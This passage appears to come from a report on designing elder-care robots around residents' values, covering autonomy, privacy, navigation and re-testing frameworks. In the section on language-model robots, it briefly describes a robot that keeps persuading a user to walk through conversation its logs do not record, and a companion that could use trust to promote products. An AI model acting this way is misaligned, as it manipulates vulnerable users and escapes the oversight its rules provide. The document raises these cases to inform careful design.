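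They also suggest two trials. In the first, the user lives with the robot for a while before she gets the options to refuse, so that she learns how useful it could be. In the second, she does without the robot for a while, so that she learns what she would miss. The second trial seems wise, since the provider may one day take the robot back. The first is hard to reconcile with a framework that puts autonomy first. It would also mislead Marie, the woman with leg ulcers, because the robot she tried would be more insistent than the one she would eventually have. She could instead have the right to refuse from the start and review what she had refused at the end of the trial.

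If the user keeps ignoring what she agreed to, the provider would eventually invite her to an interview about removing the robot, where she would see the record and could discuss it. Draper and Sorell think this might persuade her to cooperate, raise the question of whether she can still live alone, or reveal a fault in the agreement. They don't want anyone to force her, but losing the robot would also mean losing the functions she likes. They point out that several simpler devices would give people more choice than one robot that does everything. Marie could then hand back the device that prompts her to walk and keep the one that fetches her water, so a rule about fair treatment affects how many machines the engineers should build.

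The agreement would also cover data. The user could normally forbid sharing with the provider, care staff or relatives, whether as a whole group or as individuals. The software therefore needs a separate permission for each person, because a single switch for "family" would not let Louis inform one son and not the other. In their main article, Draper and Sorell add that health professionals should not use the robot's records to check whether a patient is telling the truth, unless the patient consents. They think patients with a robot should be as free to fib about their exercises as patients without one, so Marie's robot should not send her nurse an activity log by default.

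A blanket rule to collect as little information as possible can exclude a more enabling design that still protects privacy. A robot can remind its user to take her tablets at noon without collecting any information about her. If it also detects whether she has taken them, it can stay silent when she has remembered by herself, which exercises her memory and avoids a second dose. Draper and Sorell see no violation of privacy here as long as only she has access to the information.

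Pausing the monitoring is more difficult. Draper and Sorell propose that users could switch it off for short or clearly defined periods, for example during a private conversation. But a carer who mistreats a user could force her to switch it off first. Draper and Sorell cite a survey in which 2.6% of people aged 66 and over in private households reported mistreatment by a relative, close friend or care worker in the past year. They note that a user forced to do this might be no worse off than she was without a robot, and they leave open whether the robot's usefulness as a witness outweighs the loss of privacy. As a compromise, the robot could end the pause automatically and notify someone the user trusts that it took place. The notifications would still reveal patterns, such as a pause every Thursday evening, so the user would have to agree to this arrangement.

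The robot's tablet already let the user refuse, but it showed a sad face when she did. Draper and Sorell object that this is not empathy, because the face expresses a carer's disappointment rather than the user's feelings. The happy face that rewarded compliance has the same fault. They would have the face reflect only the user's own likely emotions while the robot does something she wants, which would remove the sad face for refusals. They would also add an "ask me later" button, available by default unless a medical need fixes the time. The button needs a limit on how often the robot can ask again, or it could return every ten minutes.

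Draper and Sorell also warn designers about coaxing people with "let's do it together". Company and a steady arm address Edith's reason for staying in if she is afraid of tripping, but not if she dislikes walking in the rain. The robot should therefore find out why she is refusing before it chooses how to encourage her.

These changes remained proposals because Draper and Sorell submitted their report in October 2014, as the project was ending, which left the engineers no time to build and test them within the project. Care-O-bot 3 and its tablet are now old, but newer robots can raise the same problem as the sad face. The Hyodol doll tells its owner that it has waited for her all day, and a robot that runs on a current language model can express disappointment in many ways. A team writing this requirement today should cover speech as well as faces.

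### Dori and the bathroom camera

In *A Care Robot with Ethical Sensing System for Older Adults at Home*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2022) built Dori, a robot meant to support frail people who live at home. Dori is a teddy bear on wheels with a camera, a touchscreen and a medicine dispenser. The team based it on what people told them, but did not consult the people it would watch. This is the bathroom study that illustrated the three investigations of VSD, and it is by a different team from the Korean researchers who had experts rank ten values.

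The researchers consulted 22 care workers and 25 nurses and other medical staff. In one of their dilemmas, Mr A has nearly fallen twice. He leaves the bathroom door open so the robot can monitor him, but he doesn't want it to watch him undress. Participants answered questions about this dilemma on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question | Care workers | Medical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Does the robot's observation harm dignity (1) or count as treatment (7)? | 6.05 | 4.88 |
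| Does privacy (1) or fall detection (7) matter more? | 6.41 | 5.48 |
| Should users or their guardians be able to change the privacy settings? (7 = yes) | 4.86 | 5.08 |
| If the user asks the robot to stop filming, should it continue (1) or stop at once (7)? | 3.82 | 5.28 |

The two groups differed most clearly on the last question (p = 0.018). They also differed at the usual 5% level on three others, and the care workers were always more willing to let the robot watch, so the split is probably real. It is less clear that the care workers agreed with each other. Their average of 3.82 is close to the midpoint of 4, and the standard deviation was about 2.3 points on a seven-point scale if the published measures of spread are variances, which is the only reading that reproduces the test results. Some care workers evidently wanted the robot to stop at once. The wording may also have influenced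 the answers, since one question reminded people that the robot is not a person before asking whether its filming harms dignity.

Kim and colleagues looked for a design that would satisfy the care workers while respecting the older person. Dori's camera takes a picture, and software estimates the positions of 33 points on the body, of which Dori uses 17. Dori compares each joint's position with its average over the previous four pictures. With the picture's width and height each set to 1, a shift of more than 0.05 counts as movement. A second program fits a three-dimensional figure to the points and calculates the joint angles. In a demonstration of a fall, the hip angle went from 0 to about −70 degrees. Dori can then record the fall without keeping the picture.

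Dignity and privacy lead to the norm that nobody should see Mr A undressed, and that norm leads to the requirement that the software work without stored images. But the design doesn't settle whether the robot must stop when he tells it to, which the two groups disagreed about. The camera still runs, and the setting that stops it keeping pictures can be changed. If Mr A said "Turn off the camera" while undressing, he would have to repeat himself, because Dori first explains why monitoring is necessary and asks the user to confirm. It stops if the user refuses again, but while it is performing certain tasks for a carer it asks up to three times.

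The researchers chose to follow the care workers because Dori takes over part of their job. They assumed that older people shared their families' goals, and they asked no older people. In the story, Mr A accepts monitoring except while he undresses. A requirement for the camera to turn away then, with another sensor to detect falls, would have come closer to what he wanted.

The requirement also covers only pictures. Kim and colleagues set no comparable limit for speech, although Dori uses Google's speech service and an online translator, so Mr A's words may be sent further than pictures of him.

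In their second dilemma, Mr K ignores the robot's reminder because his lunchtime medicine makes him very sleepy. Both groups opposed giving up at the first refusal and mildly agreed, with averages of about 4.8, that the robot should stop after about three attempts. The researchers therefore programmed Dori to stop after three and send a record to the family and medical staff. But the number three came from their own question, and many participants had asked in their comments for *at least* three offers. The researchers also set no requirement based on Mr K's reason for refusing, though a doctor would find it more useful to know that the medicine makes him sleepy than that he refused it three times.

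### Responsiveness, followed down to the code

Landuyt interned at Heemskerk Innovative Technology, a small Dutch robotics company, while writing his thesis at Delft. He developed navigation software for PAL Robotics' Tiago, a wheeled robot with arms, which would carry supplies along the corridors of hospitals and care homes. He planned to follow van Wynsberghe's care-centred method (CCVSD), which compares a care practice before and after a robot is introduced, but it gave the engineers little help with the programming in between.

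One engineer told Landuyt that a robot's payload is easy to measure, but a patient's experience of the robot is subjective and therefore hard to consider during development. The project leader said they left validation until the last moment because they had no structure for it. Landuyt concludes that the engineers had good intentions but lacked tools. His conclusion is plausible, but it rests on interviews with four people at the company where he was working, and they were unlikely to tell him if they didn't care about patients.

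He counts 19 people in the first round of interviews. The four engineers had formal interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. On the care side, he mostly observed another project's interviews and asked nurses and therapists extra questions when he met them. The two groups used the same words differently. For care staff, a responsive carer makes the patient feel heard, while an engineer's example of responsiveness was a button that clicks when pressed.

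To connect the two, Landuyt adapted van de Poel's layers into what he calls a prospective value hierarchy, "prospective" because the team fills it in before building anything. Responsiveness passes through it as follows:

1. Value: responsiveness, meaning that people perceive that the robot has reacted to them.
2. Norm: legibility, meaning that people can tell from the robot's movement where it is going.
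3. Requirement: the robot must show its intention in its path, for example by turning before it sets off.
4. Settings: no sliding sideways, a top speed of 0.4 metres per second and a top turning rate of 1.5 radians (about 86 degrees) per second.

Turning a value into a norm already loses part of its meaning. A robot can be legible, in that a patient can see exactly where it is going, and still leave the patient feeling ignored. Legibility is a reasonable norm for a robot that passes people in a corridor, but would be a poor one for a robot that talks to them.

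The settings deliberately sacrifice some efficiency. The Tiago's wheels let it slide sideways without turning, which is quick but gives people no warning. The software prevents this by modelling the robot as a vehicle that can only drive and turn. It also sets the minimum speed to zero, so the robot can't reverse. This second restriction wasn't based on any value in the hierarchy, and a nurse pushing a bed past the robot might well want it to back out of her way.

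Within these limits, the robot chooses its path with a cost function, a formula that gives each possible path a score. Every 0.05 seconds, the software generates 250 paths reaching three seconds ahead, and it favours those with low scores. In simplified form:

Total cost = (goal weight × goal cost) + (safety weight × obstacle cost) + (social weight × momentum cost)

The goal cost favours progress towards the destination, and the obstacle cost keeps the robot away from things it could hit. The momentum cost depends on the positions and velocities of the robot and a nearby person. The software calculates a quantity whose sign shows which side they are passing on. The sign stays the same while the robot keeps to its side and flips if the robot switches sides.

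The program scores each step, and lower scores are better. A step that keeps the same sign scores −11 times the size of that quantity, and a step that flips it scores +10. If the quantity goes from 0.5 to 0.6, the step scores −11 × 0.5, or −5.5. If it goes from 0.5 to −0.1, the step scores +10. Changing sides is 15.5 points worse here, so the robot will usually stay on its side even if the other side is slightly quicker.

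Landuyt had inherited these numbers in code from an earlier project, and changing one meant editing the program. Since the goal cost has a weight of 2, he infers that the robot values politeness 5.5 times as much as efficiency, but the two weights multiply different quantities, so their ratio doesn't show this. If an engineer measured the remaining distance in centimetres instead of metres, a goal cost based on distance would grow a hundredfold while its weight stayed at 2. To compare the terms, a team would have to record how much each contributes to the scores in actual runs, or change a weight and watch what the robot does. His broader point still holds, because the −11 affects who gives way in a corridor and nobody had chosen it with a care home in mind.

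The code contains other choices of this kind. As listed, it sets the robot to track two people, so a third person in the corridor would not affect the momentum cost. In the simulator Landuyt used, the robot's laser scanner often failed to detect people who were visible on the screen, so he wrote a program that told the robot where they were. A team that overlooked this problem could have tested attentiveness with a robot that detected no one in the corridor.

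### What the evaluators preferred

Landuyt then showed 20 people, mostly care staff, managers and engineers, pairs of short videos of a robot in a simulated hospital corridor. The scenes were a busy hallway, a narrow passage and a nurse rushing to an emergency. In each pair, one video showed the standard planner, Nav2, which tends to react late and then stop, and the other showed the social planner with the momentum cost. Participants said which they would install permanently.

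He reports that hospital participants preferred the standard planner because it was predictable, while care home participants preferred the social one because it seemed attentive when it gave way. He therefore recommends different settings for hospitals and care homes. His list of individual choices covers only 16 of the 20 participants and gives this conclusion little support. The table shows how many chose the social planner.

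| Workplace or home | Busy hallway | Narrow passage | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes for older people | 3 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Hospitals | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Clinics and disability care | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Most participants from homes for older people also chose the standard planner in the two everyday scenes. Even if all four missing participants came from such homes and preferred the social planner, it would still lose by five to six in the narrow passage. People's reasons may have differed more than their choices. But the situation clearly mattered more than the institution, since 14 of the 16 wanted the social planner in the emergency and only two in the narrow passage. This suggests requiring the robot to clear the way for anyone in a hurry, in any building, more than it suggests separate modes for hospitals and care homes.

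All 16 participants also judged the same hospital corridor, so the study compares people from different workplaces, not the robot's performance in different places. Only one participant was a patient.

The simulation revealed gaps in the legibility requirement. The social planner moved much more smoothly than the standard planner. Its median jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 3 to 4 metres per second cubed in the everyday scenes, compared with 12 to 14 for the standard planner and a comfort limit of 5. But it often came within 0.45 metres of people, which Landuyt had classed as an intrusion. In the narrow passage, its path was about 1.5 times the straight-line distance, compared with 1.2 for the standard planner. Landuyt acknowledges that the comparison was uneven because only the standard planner had a map of the building. The simulated people also walked fixed routes and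 never reacted to the robot.

Landuyt's recommendations show how easily a requirement can depart from the evidence behind it. In one table, he advises that robots should pass people closely in hospitals and keep a wide distance in care homes, but he later recommends the reverse. An engineer who read only one of these pages could build the opposite of what the interviews supported. He also recommends that care-home robots stop rather than steer around people, although he reports that care-home participants disliked it when the standard planner stopped and waited. For hospitals, he recommends an average speed above 0.8 metres per second, which is twice the social planner's maximum.

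Landuyt's practical suggestions are more dependable. Before writing new code, a team would go through its borrowed software, list every cost function and check whether the weights are adjustable. It would also check how the simulator represents people and decide what the robot should do if a sensor fails. He made some of his own settings adjustable at launch, which cut the time for trying a new value from about four minutes to seconds. At that speed, a team could change a setting during a visit and ask a resident which version she prefers. He also proposes a slider that would let care staff choose between urgency and comfort. It would need limits that residents had agreed to, since staff in a hurry would have a reason to push it towards urgency.

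### What IEEE 7000 and BS 8611 ask for

Two published standards cover this step in different ways. The first, IEEE 7000-2021, describes a process for addressing ethical concerns during system design. ISO and IEC adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Sarah Spiekermann helped lead its development, and it elicits values using the same three moral theories as her questions, which can help to draw up a first list of values. The team then ranks the values, derives "ethical value requirements" from them, and turns these into requirements for the system or measures for the organisation. It records the value and decision behind each requirement in a value register.

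BS 8611 is a British guide to the ethical design and use of robots, first published in 2016, with a new edition from BSI in 2023. It starts from harm and extends ordinary safety risk assessment to ethical hazards, such as deception, loss of privacy or excessive dependence on the robot. Designers identify the hazards, estimate the risks, reduce them and check that the measures work. As guidance, it does not bind manufacturers the way a specification would.

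A hazard assessment would quickly identify a camera that watches Mr A undress. It would be less likely to reveal that Edith wants to walk with her neighbour, since a robot that never mentions the neighbour does no obvious harm. A team could sensibly use the IEEE process to derive its requirements and the British guide to check them for hazards.

Neither document settles whether the robot should obey Mr A or the care workers. A company could follow both documents, keep excellent records and still make a bad decision. The records would at least let others find and challenge it.

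### How values get lost on the way

Some values never become requirements. Landuyt discussed six values with his participants but included only three in his hierarchy, leaving out responsibility, competence and reciprocity. A value can also stay in the hierarchy but lose the meaning participants gave it. When discussing justice, care staff feared that the robot would exclude older people who did not understand it. In the hierarchy, justice became the ability to switch between hospital and care-home settings, which doesn't help residents who don't understand the robot in either setting.

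Engineers often drop values they can't put a number on, but a requirement can also be a test with people or a staff duty. Two examples that are easy to check are "nine out of ten residents can tell on which side the robot will pass" and "the physiotherapist telephones if a resident hasn't walked for a week".

The opposite failure is a requirement that nobody can trace back to a reason. A new engineer at Heemskerk might notice that the Tiago wastes time by turning before it moves, and restore its ability to slide sideways. Without a record, she wouldn't know that the turn shows people where the robot is going. Her colleagues might also keep the −11 for years only because it looks deliberate.

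The hardest failure to spot is a default, such as the limit of two tracked people, that an engineer sets without realising it affects anybody's values. A roboticist told Landuyt that noise often doesn't matter in homes for older people because many residents are hard of hearing. If a programmer based a volume setting on that assumption, residents with good hearing would have to live with it. Before each release, somebody should list the settings that people near the robot will notice and ask who chose them. People often answer that a setting came with the software, which is a good reason to review it.

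### A short traceability table

Part of the record for Edith's robot might look like this. The requirements and their numbers are invented, and a real record would also include dates and the alternatives the team rejected.

| Value | Norm | Requirement | Evidence | Decided by | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A refusal ends the matter for the day | After two refusals, no walking prompts until 9 a.m. | Two attempts: Edith's interview. 9 a.m.: a guess | Edith and her physiotherapist | Prompt log; ask Edith after a month |
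| Autonomy | Edith can choose her own time | An "ask me later" button, at most twice a day | ACCOMPANY proposal; the limit is a guess | Designer | Does she use it to postpone or to refuse? |
| Privacy | Edith decides who learns of a refusal | A separate permission for each person, off at first | ACCOMPANY focus groups and proposal | Edith | Ask her who can see what |
| Safety | Someone checks on her after a serious fall | Call her chosen contact after ten minutes on the floor | A Dutch carer's suggestion in ACCOMPANY | Edith, in the agreement | Staged falls with an actor |
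| Enablement | A person follows up when prompts fail | Physiotherapist telephones after a week without walks | Physiotherapist's interview | Physiotherapist and her manager | Call records |
| Social connectedness | Walks can be shared | The robot offers to invite the neighbour, who can opt out | Edith's interview; the neighbour's consent | Edith and the neighbour | Ask both of them |

The last requirement in the table affects the neighbour, who never asked for a robot, so the team needs their agreement as well as Edith's. The follow-up call involves no software, but it belongs in the table because the prompts may achieve little if nobody reacts when they fail.

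The evidence column is the most useful one when something goes wrong, though teams will be most tempted to leave it out. Suppose Edith complains after six weeks that the robot gives up too easily. The team can see that the limit of two attempts came from her, while the silence until nine the next morning was somebody's guess. It can change the guess first, perhaps by letting the robot ask once more before supper, and keep her limit until she wants a different one.

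## Checking the framework again when robots are in use

If Edith complains after six weeks that her robot gives up too easily, changing one setting may be enough. Other complaints show that the framework behind the settings was wrong, or that it was right at first but no longer fits. The team wrote it before anyone had lived with the robot. Since then, people have learned what the robot is really like, carers have rearranged their work around it, and a software update may have changed what it can do. People's values may also have changed.

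Software updates are easy to overlook. *Analysing the role of complexity in explaining the fortunes of technology programmes* describes a British study of video consultations in which an automatic Skype upgrade stopped the program working on clinic computers until an administrator reauthorised it. Clinicians noticed the problem and had to hold some remote clinics by telephone. But when an update makes a robot more talkative or persistent, the person who lives with it may be the only one who notices.

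### What happened when humanoids moved into care homes

*Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 18 studies of humanoid robots in residential care. Five came from earlier reviews covering 200 papers, and 13 came from a March 2022 search of six databases that returned 1,038 articles. All 18 included interviews or other qualitative evidence from both residents and carers. The review sorts the reported benefits and problems under Tronto's four moral elements of care.

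| Element | Where robots helped | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Little evidence; carers noticed what the robots missed | A robot dismissed a man's worry about his medicine doses, and kept playing music that upset a woman with traumatic memories |
| Responsibility | No robot took responsibility for care by itself | Carers had to operate the robots, move them and cope with breakdowns |
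| Competence | Night monitoring reduced carers' fatigue, and a robot led exercises for carers who disliked doing so in public | A robot for group walks kept to a fixed route and speed, so carers could not adapt the walk to the residents |
| Responsiveness | Some teams changed the robot after feedback, for example by having it ask for residents' favourite songs | Many short trials ended once researchers had collected people's opinions |

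The most important finding for anyone who wrote a framework with only residents in mind is that robots made extra work for staff. Carers using a small humanoid robot called Zora had to type its side of each conversation. Group activities took two carers, one for the robot and one for the residents, in a sector where often only one is available. In another home, carers moved a heavy robot long distances between rooms during the pandemic because driving it by remote control was slow and it could not get over doorsteps. Some carers compared a robot to another patient with dementia. Others asked why their employers bought expensive robots instead of raising wages.

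Yuan and colleagues propose four design principles. Designers should address the needs of carers as well as residents. They should weigh a robot's benefits against its costs, and consider whether a simpler device, such as a CD player, would be enough. They should divide the work so that people do the tasks that need empathy or constant adjustment. They should also keep improving the robot throughout its use and let carers adapt it. In one home, carers designed games that proved more popular than the researchers' games. The last principle gives designers a continuing duty of care, which few project budgets cover.

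The review left out findings that fitted none of the four elements, so it shows how robots affected these four values but could not reveal a fifth. In one study, a robot's flashing eyes frightened residents and disturbed their sleep. The review counts this as a failure of attentiveness, but another team might have added "rest" to its list. Only one researcher did the searching, extraction and analysis, though the team discussed the results. Some of the evidence is also dated. Robots with current language models would respond much better to a worry about medicine, though they would still need someone to help them over a doorstep.

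### Opinions that change without much contact

Views of robots can also shift among people who have hardly used them. Turja, Taipale and colleagues (2021), in *Positive Turn in Elder-Care Workers' Views Toward Telecare Robots*, surveyed Finnish elder-care workers in late 2016 and again in late 2020. Of the 3,800 workers in the first survey, they could reach 426 who had volunteered for a second, and 238 replied. Most had still never used a care robot.

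| Average answer | 2016 | 2020 | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness of telecare robots (1 to 10) | 5.31 | 6.84 | Partial η² = 0.21 |
| Conflict between care robots and one's own values (higher means more conflict) | 3.40 | 2.33 | d = 0.68 |

The first effect size means that the survey year accounted for about a fifth of the variation within each person's answers. The second appears to compare the average change with how much individual changes varied. Both are substantial, but about a fifth of respondents came to see more conflict with their values, and about a third of the whole group still thought robots and care work did not fit together.

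A better fit with personal values was the only factor that helped explain why workers changed their minds about the usefulness of robots. It explains only part of the change, because a one-point improvement in fit went with a rise of 0.38 points in perceived usefulness, while the passage of time alone went with a rise of 1.76. Experience with robots didn't explain the change, although the share of workers who had some rose from 21% to 43%. The pandemic doesn't seem to explain it either, because workers who found it more stressful did not change their minds more than others. Turja and colleagues suggest that government programmes and reports of successful trials may have influenced people.

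People's answers in 2016 were almost unrelated to their own answers in 2020, with correlations of −0.02 for usefulness and 0.06 for values. Turja and colleagues read this as a sign of change, but a general rise in enthusiasm would not produce it. If everyone had become one point keener, the keenest in 2016 would still have been the keenest in 2020. Either individuals changed their minds in very different ways, or there was an error in the measurement or in matching the questionnaires. A matching error would not affect the rise in the averages, but it could undermine the explanation based on personal values.

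People's opinions may change after a robot arrives for reasons other than the robot. Asking the same questions in a similar home without one would help a team checking a framework tell which changes are due to the robot. Managers should not answer for their staff, because in 2020 workers with managerial experience had about three times the odds of seeing robots as compatible with their values, compared with workers without it. Opinions do not always change, though, and the older Americans who lived with Jibo kept much the same overall judgements for a year.

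### Five kinds of value change

Ibo van de Poel, who devised the values hierarchy, pointed out in *Design for value change* (2018) that researchers in value sensitive design had paid little attention to how values change once people adopt a technology. Value change happens over time, unlike a value tension, which exists between values at one time. His five kinds of value change appear below as he and his colleagues explain them in later work, with care-robot examples added.

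| Kind of change | An example from other technology | A possible care-robot case |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in the twentieth century | Users want a companion robot to keep the same character |
| An existing value becomes relevant | Health, once neighbours suffered from wind-turbine noise | Sleep, once a robot's lights keep residents awake |
| Priorities change | Car designers give more weight to people outside the car | A user puts privacy above company after confiding in the robot |
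| The meaning of a value changes | People felt that Google Glass invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording | Privacy comes to include what a robot remembers |
| The specification changes | The EU outlawed battery cages, so hen housing needed new requirements | A limit on reminders has to cover persuasion in ordinary conversation |

Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, attribute such changes to new information, new moral experiences and new moral problems. An 84-year-old's basic values are less certain to change in a few months. Van de Poel (2022), in *Understanding value change*, describes psychological theories that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. He also describes studies that found later changes after events such as migration. If those theories are right, Edith's values may stay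 the same while she learns what they require of a robot. The team should therefore expect changes in the meaning and specification of values more often than new values.

Van de Poel also separates describing a change from judging whether it is an improvement. Suppose nobody in a care home objects to the robot's camera after six months. If residents have seen who can view the pictures and are satisfied, the team has a reason to relax its rules. But if they complained three times and gave up, the team has failed them.

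### Designing for values that may change

Some changes can be anticipated. Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend writing scenarios that start from present moral views, imagine the controversies a technology might cause and then imagine how people might settle them. Small trials and monitoring throughout the product's life can catch what the scenarios miss. They also recommend three design features:

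- Adaptability: people can change the technology. In an example from Felber and colleagues, a carer who comes to care less about efficiency turns off some of the automation.
- Flexibility in use: people can use the same technology differently. A granddaughter who disliked monitoring her grandmother through a wearable device might come to use it for keeping in touch.
- Value robustness: the design still works well enough if people rank or interpret the values differently.

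Value robustness needs a clearer rule. Van Der Weij and colleagues want a design that is "good enough" under different sets of values, but they advise choosing the one with the best average score, which may be a different design. In this invented example, a team scores two robots for Edith out of ten.

| What Edith puts first | Chatty coach | Plain reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement | 10 | 7 |
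| Company | 9 | 6 |
| Privacy | 2 | 6 |
| Average | 7.0 | 6.3 |

The coach has the better average score but would suit Edith poorly if she came to care most about privacy. If the team requires a score of at least five in every row, only the plain reminder passes. Requiring a minimum is safer when a low score would mean serious harm, and using the average is reasonable when a low score would mean mild annoyance. A chatty coach would be better than either if it had a setting Edith could find that made it a plain reminder.

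### What robots with language models add

A scripted robot chooses from lines that somebody wrote and could check, whereas a large language model composes each reply. Suppose an update gives Edith's robot such a model. The robot still stops prompting her to walk after two refusals, as her framework requires, but over tea it remarks on how well her neighbour has looked since taking up walking. The prompt log does not record the remark, and the rule no longer does what Edith wanted.

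Language models have clearly made robots easier to talk to. In *Acceptability and Usability of a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) studied a robot in a geriatric care institution. Acceptability scores rose from 15.4 to 22.5 out of 30 over the course of that team's work, and usability scores from 47.9 to 69.3 out of 100, according to Qiu, Liu and Hao (2026) in *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care*. The team also refined the robot in other ways, so the language model may not explain all of the improvement.

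Fluent speech makes truthfulness more important. Qiu and colleagues describe robots that invented facts or gave outdated information. One of their examples, a study with older Swedes, used GPT-3.5. Current models make far fewer such mistakes, but those that remain may be harder for a listener to spot. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that bad advice may carry more weight when it comes from a trusted confidant, and that a companion could use this trust to promote a product. Designers of scripted robots could prevent such promotion by leaving it out of the script.

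Truthfulness also applies to how the robot presents itself. 凤凰网's *研究发现：老年群体更看重AI陪伴聊天机器人的真实感* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a Singapore study in which 140 people aged 60 to 89 tried Ami Chat, a language-model chatbot. People who found it more genuine were more willing to use it. After the researchers controlled for how close the exchange felt, people who found it more human-like were less willing to use it. These are correlations, and Ami Chat has no robot body, but the findings are a good reason to ask users before making a robot seem more human.

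Confidentiality changes as well, because people tend to say more to a robot that converses well. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Factors Influencing Conversational Engagement in Robot-Delivered Individual Cognitive Stimulation Therapy*, analysed robot-led therapy sessions with people with dementia at home. Personalised prompts led people to give longer answers and talk more about themselves than generic prompts did. This is good for the therapy, but it also gives the robot more personal information to store and possibly pass on. According to *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, 17 people in London and eight outpatients with mild cognitive impairment in Osaka saw some promise in a companion robot with a language model. Their worries included privacy, control of the data, shallow or slow conversation, unequal access and the loss of human contact.

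People who grow attached to a conversational partner may also want it to stay the same. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises research on Replika, a companion chatbot, whose users reported intense loss when the company abruptly changed or ended the relationship. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), one user complained to a chatbot that it had stopped sending poems and flowers: "you don't do those things anymore." These studies justify asking about continuity, but they were not about older people with robots, so they don't establish how much it matters to someone like Edith.

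Older people may also want more than company from such a robot. *From digital companionship to capability building* argues that researchers focus too narrowly on companionship when they judge conversational AI for older people, many of whom want to learn, make things or take part in civic life. They may also want to stay in charge of these activities. Qiu and colleagues describe a drawing study in which older adults preferred to approve or reject a robot's suggestions rather than leave the decisions to it.

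Not all of these concerns require new values. Learning fits the existing definition of enablement, confidentiality belongs under privacy, and a framework that includes trust could be extended to truthfulness. Continuity is the best candidate for a new value, because a robot that is safe, private, truthful and good company could still upset its user if its personality suddenly changed.

### A routine for re-testing

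There is no standard schedule for these checks. The following proposal would suit a care home or an organisation that supplies robots to people's own homes.

| When | What to find out | Whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot arrives | How people manage now, and what they hope for and fear | Users, carers and relatives, and if possible people in a similar home without a robot |
| Second week | What confuses or frightens people, and what extra work there is | Users, and staff on every shift |
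| Third month | Whether the values, definitions and priorities still fit | Everyone from the first round, and anyone who has stopped using the robot |
| Every year | The same again | The same groups, plus new residents and staff |
| After a major event | Whatever the event has put in doubt | The people it affected |

Major events that call for a check include a serious accident, a user's loss of mental capacity, and any update that changes how the robot talks, what it stores or who receives its data. A user's death also calls for one, because someone must decide what happens to the robot's stored data. So does moving the robot to a different kind of institution, although in Landuyt's videos people's choices depended more on the situation than on the institution.

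A small project can check more often, as Arthanat and colleagues did with their monthly interviews of five couples.

The log should include refusals, manual overrides, breakdowns, software versions, the time staff spend on the robot, and signs that people are working around the robot, such as a towel over its camera. It should not include recordings of conversations unless the user has agreed, because recording without consent would invade the privacy that the check is meant to protect.

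Interviewers should word their questions the same way each time and ask for a recent example. Edith might rate privacy equally important in March and June but be thinking in March of the camera and in June of the things she confides. If her answer has changed, they can ask whether she has learned something, the robot behaves differently, the word means something else to her, or her priorities have shifted. Staff should be able to answer anonymously because, as Van de Poel describes, a whole group can follow a norm that its members privately dislike when each believes the others approve. Staff may keep using a robot routinely for this reason.

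**How to test an update.** The team can keep a set of difficult conversations, such as ones where somebody refuses a walk, asks whether the robot is a person, or says "don't tell my daughter", and try them on the new version before residents get it. Because a language model's replies vary, one good answer is little evidence that the next will also be good. If a fault occurs independently in one in 20 conversations, ten attempts have a 40% chance of revealing it and 60 attempts have a 95% chance.

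**When to reopen the framework.** A robot that breaks its rules needs repair. If a robot follows a rule that no longer serves the value behind it, the team should rewrite the rule. The team should reopen the framework when the robot serves the listed values as intended but somebody affected still has a serious objection, or when the robot gets an ability or a group of users that the framework never covered. One case is enough if the harm is grave. For lesser objections, the team can first consult the other affected groups. A drop in use isn't a sufficient reason to reopen the framework, because the user may have been ill or bored.

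Once the research project has ended, the organisation that provides the robot should name one person to look after the framework, with a small group of users and carers who can have a function switched off while they investigate. Its contract with the maker should require the maker to announce updates, allow the organisation to delay or reverse them, and set out what happens if the maker closes. When someone buys a robot privately, nobody has this role. However, Sweatman reports that some American states subsidise companion robots through public health-care programmes. Those programmes could make such terms a condition of payment.

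Each version of the framework needs to record its date, what changed, the evidence for the change, who decided and any dissent. *In pursuit of rigour and accountability in participatory design* suggests a useful question for the record: which values kept their significance throughout the process? Users should hear about a change before it happens, in words such as "From Monday, the robot can remember what you tell it. Would you like that, or shall we leave it off?" Someone with dementia may need to hear this again when the robot first mentions something they told it the week before.

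### What the checks cost, and why they are rare

As a rough estimate, a care home might interview 12 people four times each in the first year. At half an hour per interview and half an hour for notes, that takes 48 hours of an interviewer's time. Reading the logs for an hour a month adds 12 hours, testing four updates adds another 12, and two 90-minute meetings of six people add 18. The total is 90 hours, or nearly two and a half weeks of full-time work, not counting the interviewees' own time or a comparison home. Those hours cost little compared with the price of many robots, but the home has to fit them into a staff rota that may already have gaps.

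Research funding also tends to run out when the framework should be checked again, as it did in ACCOMPANY. Makers and managers presumably have little interest in evidence that a robot they have just sold or bought is unwelcome. Qiu and colleagues found that even when researchers study robots in use, few systematically report how the robots fail or how carers should step in.

Studies that last long enough are usually tiny. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 who had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Psychological scales showed no consistent improvement, but the women enjoyed talking to the robot and four wanted to keep using it. These results are encouraging, but if one user in ten would eventually develop a serious objection, a group of five would have only a 41% chance of including such a person.

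A home that can't spare 90 hours could start with the third-month interviews and the update tests. The interviews should include night staff, who would probably be the first to hear about problems such as a robot's flashing eyes.
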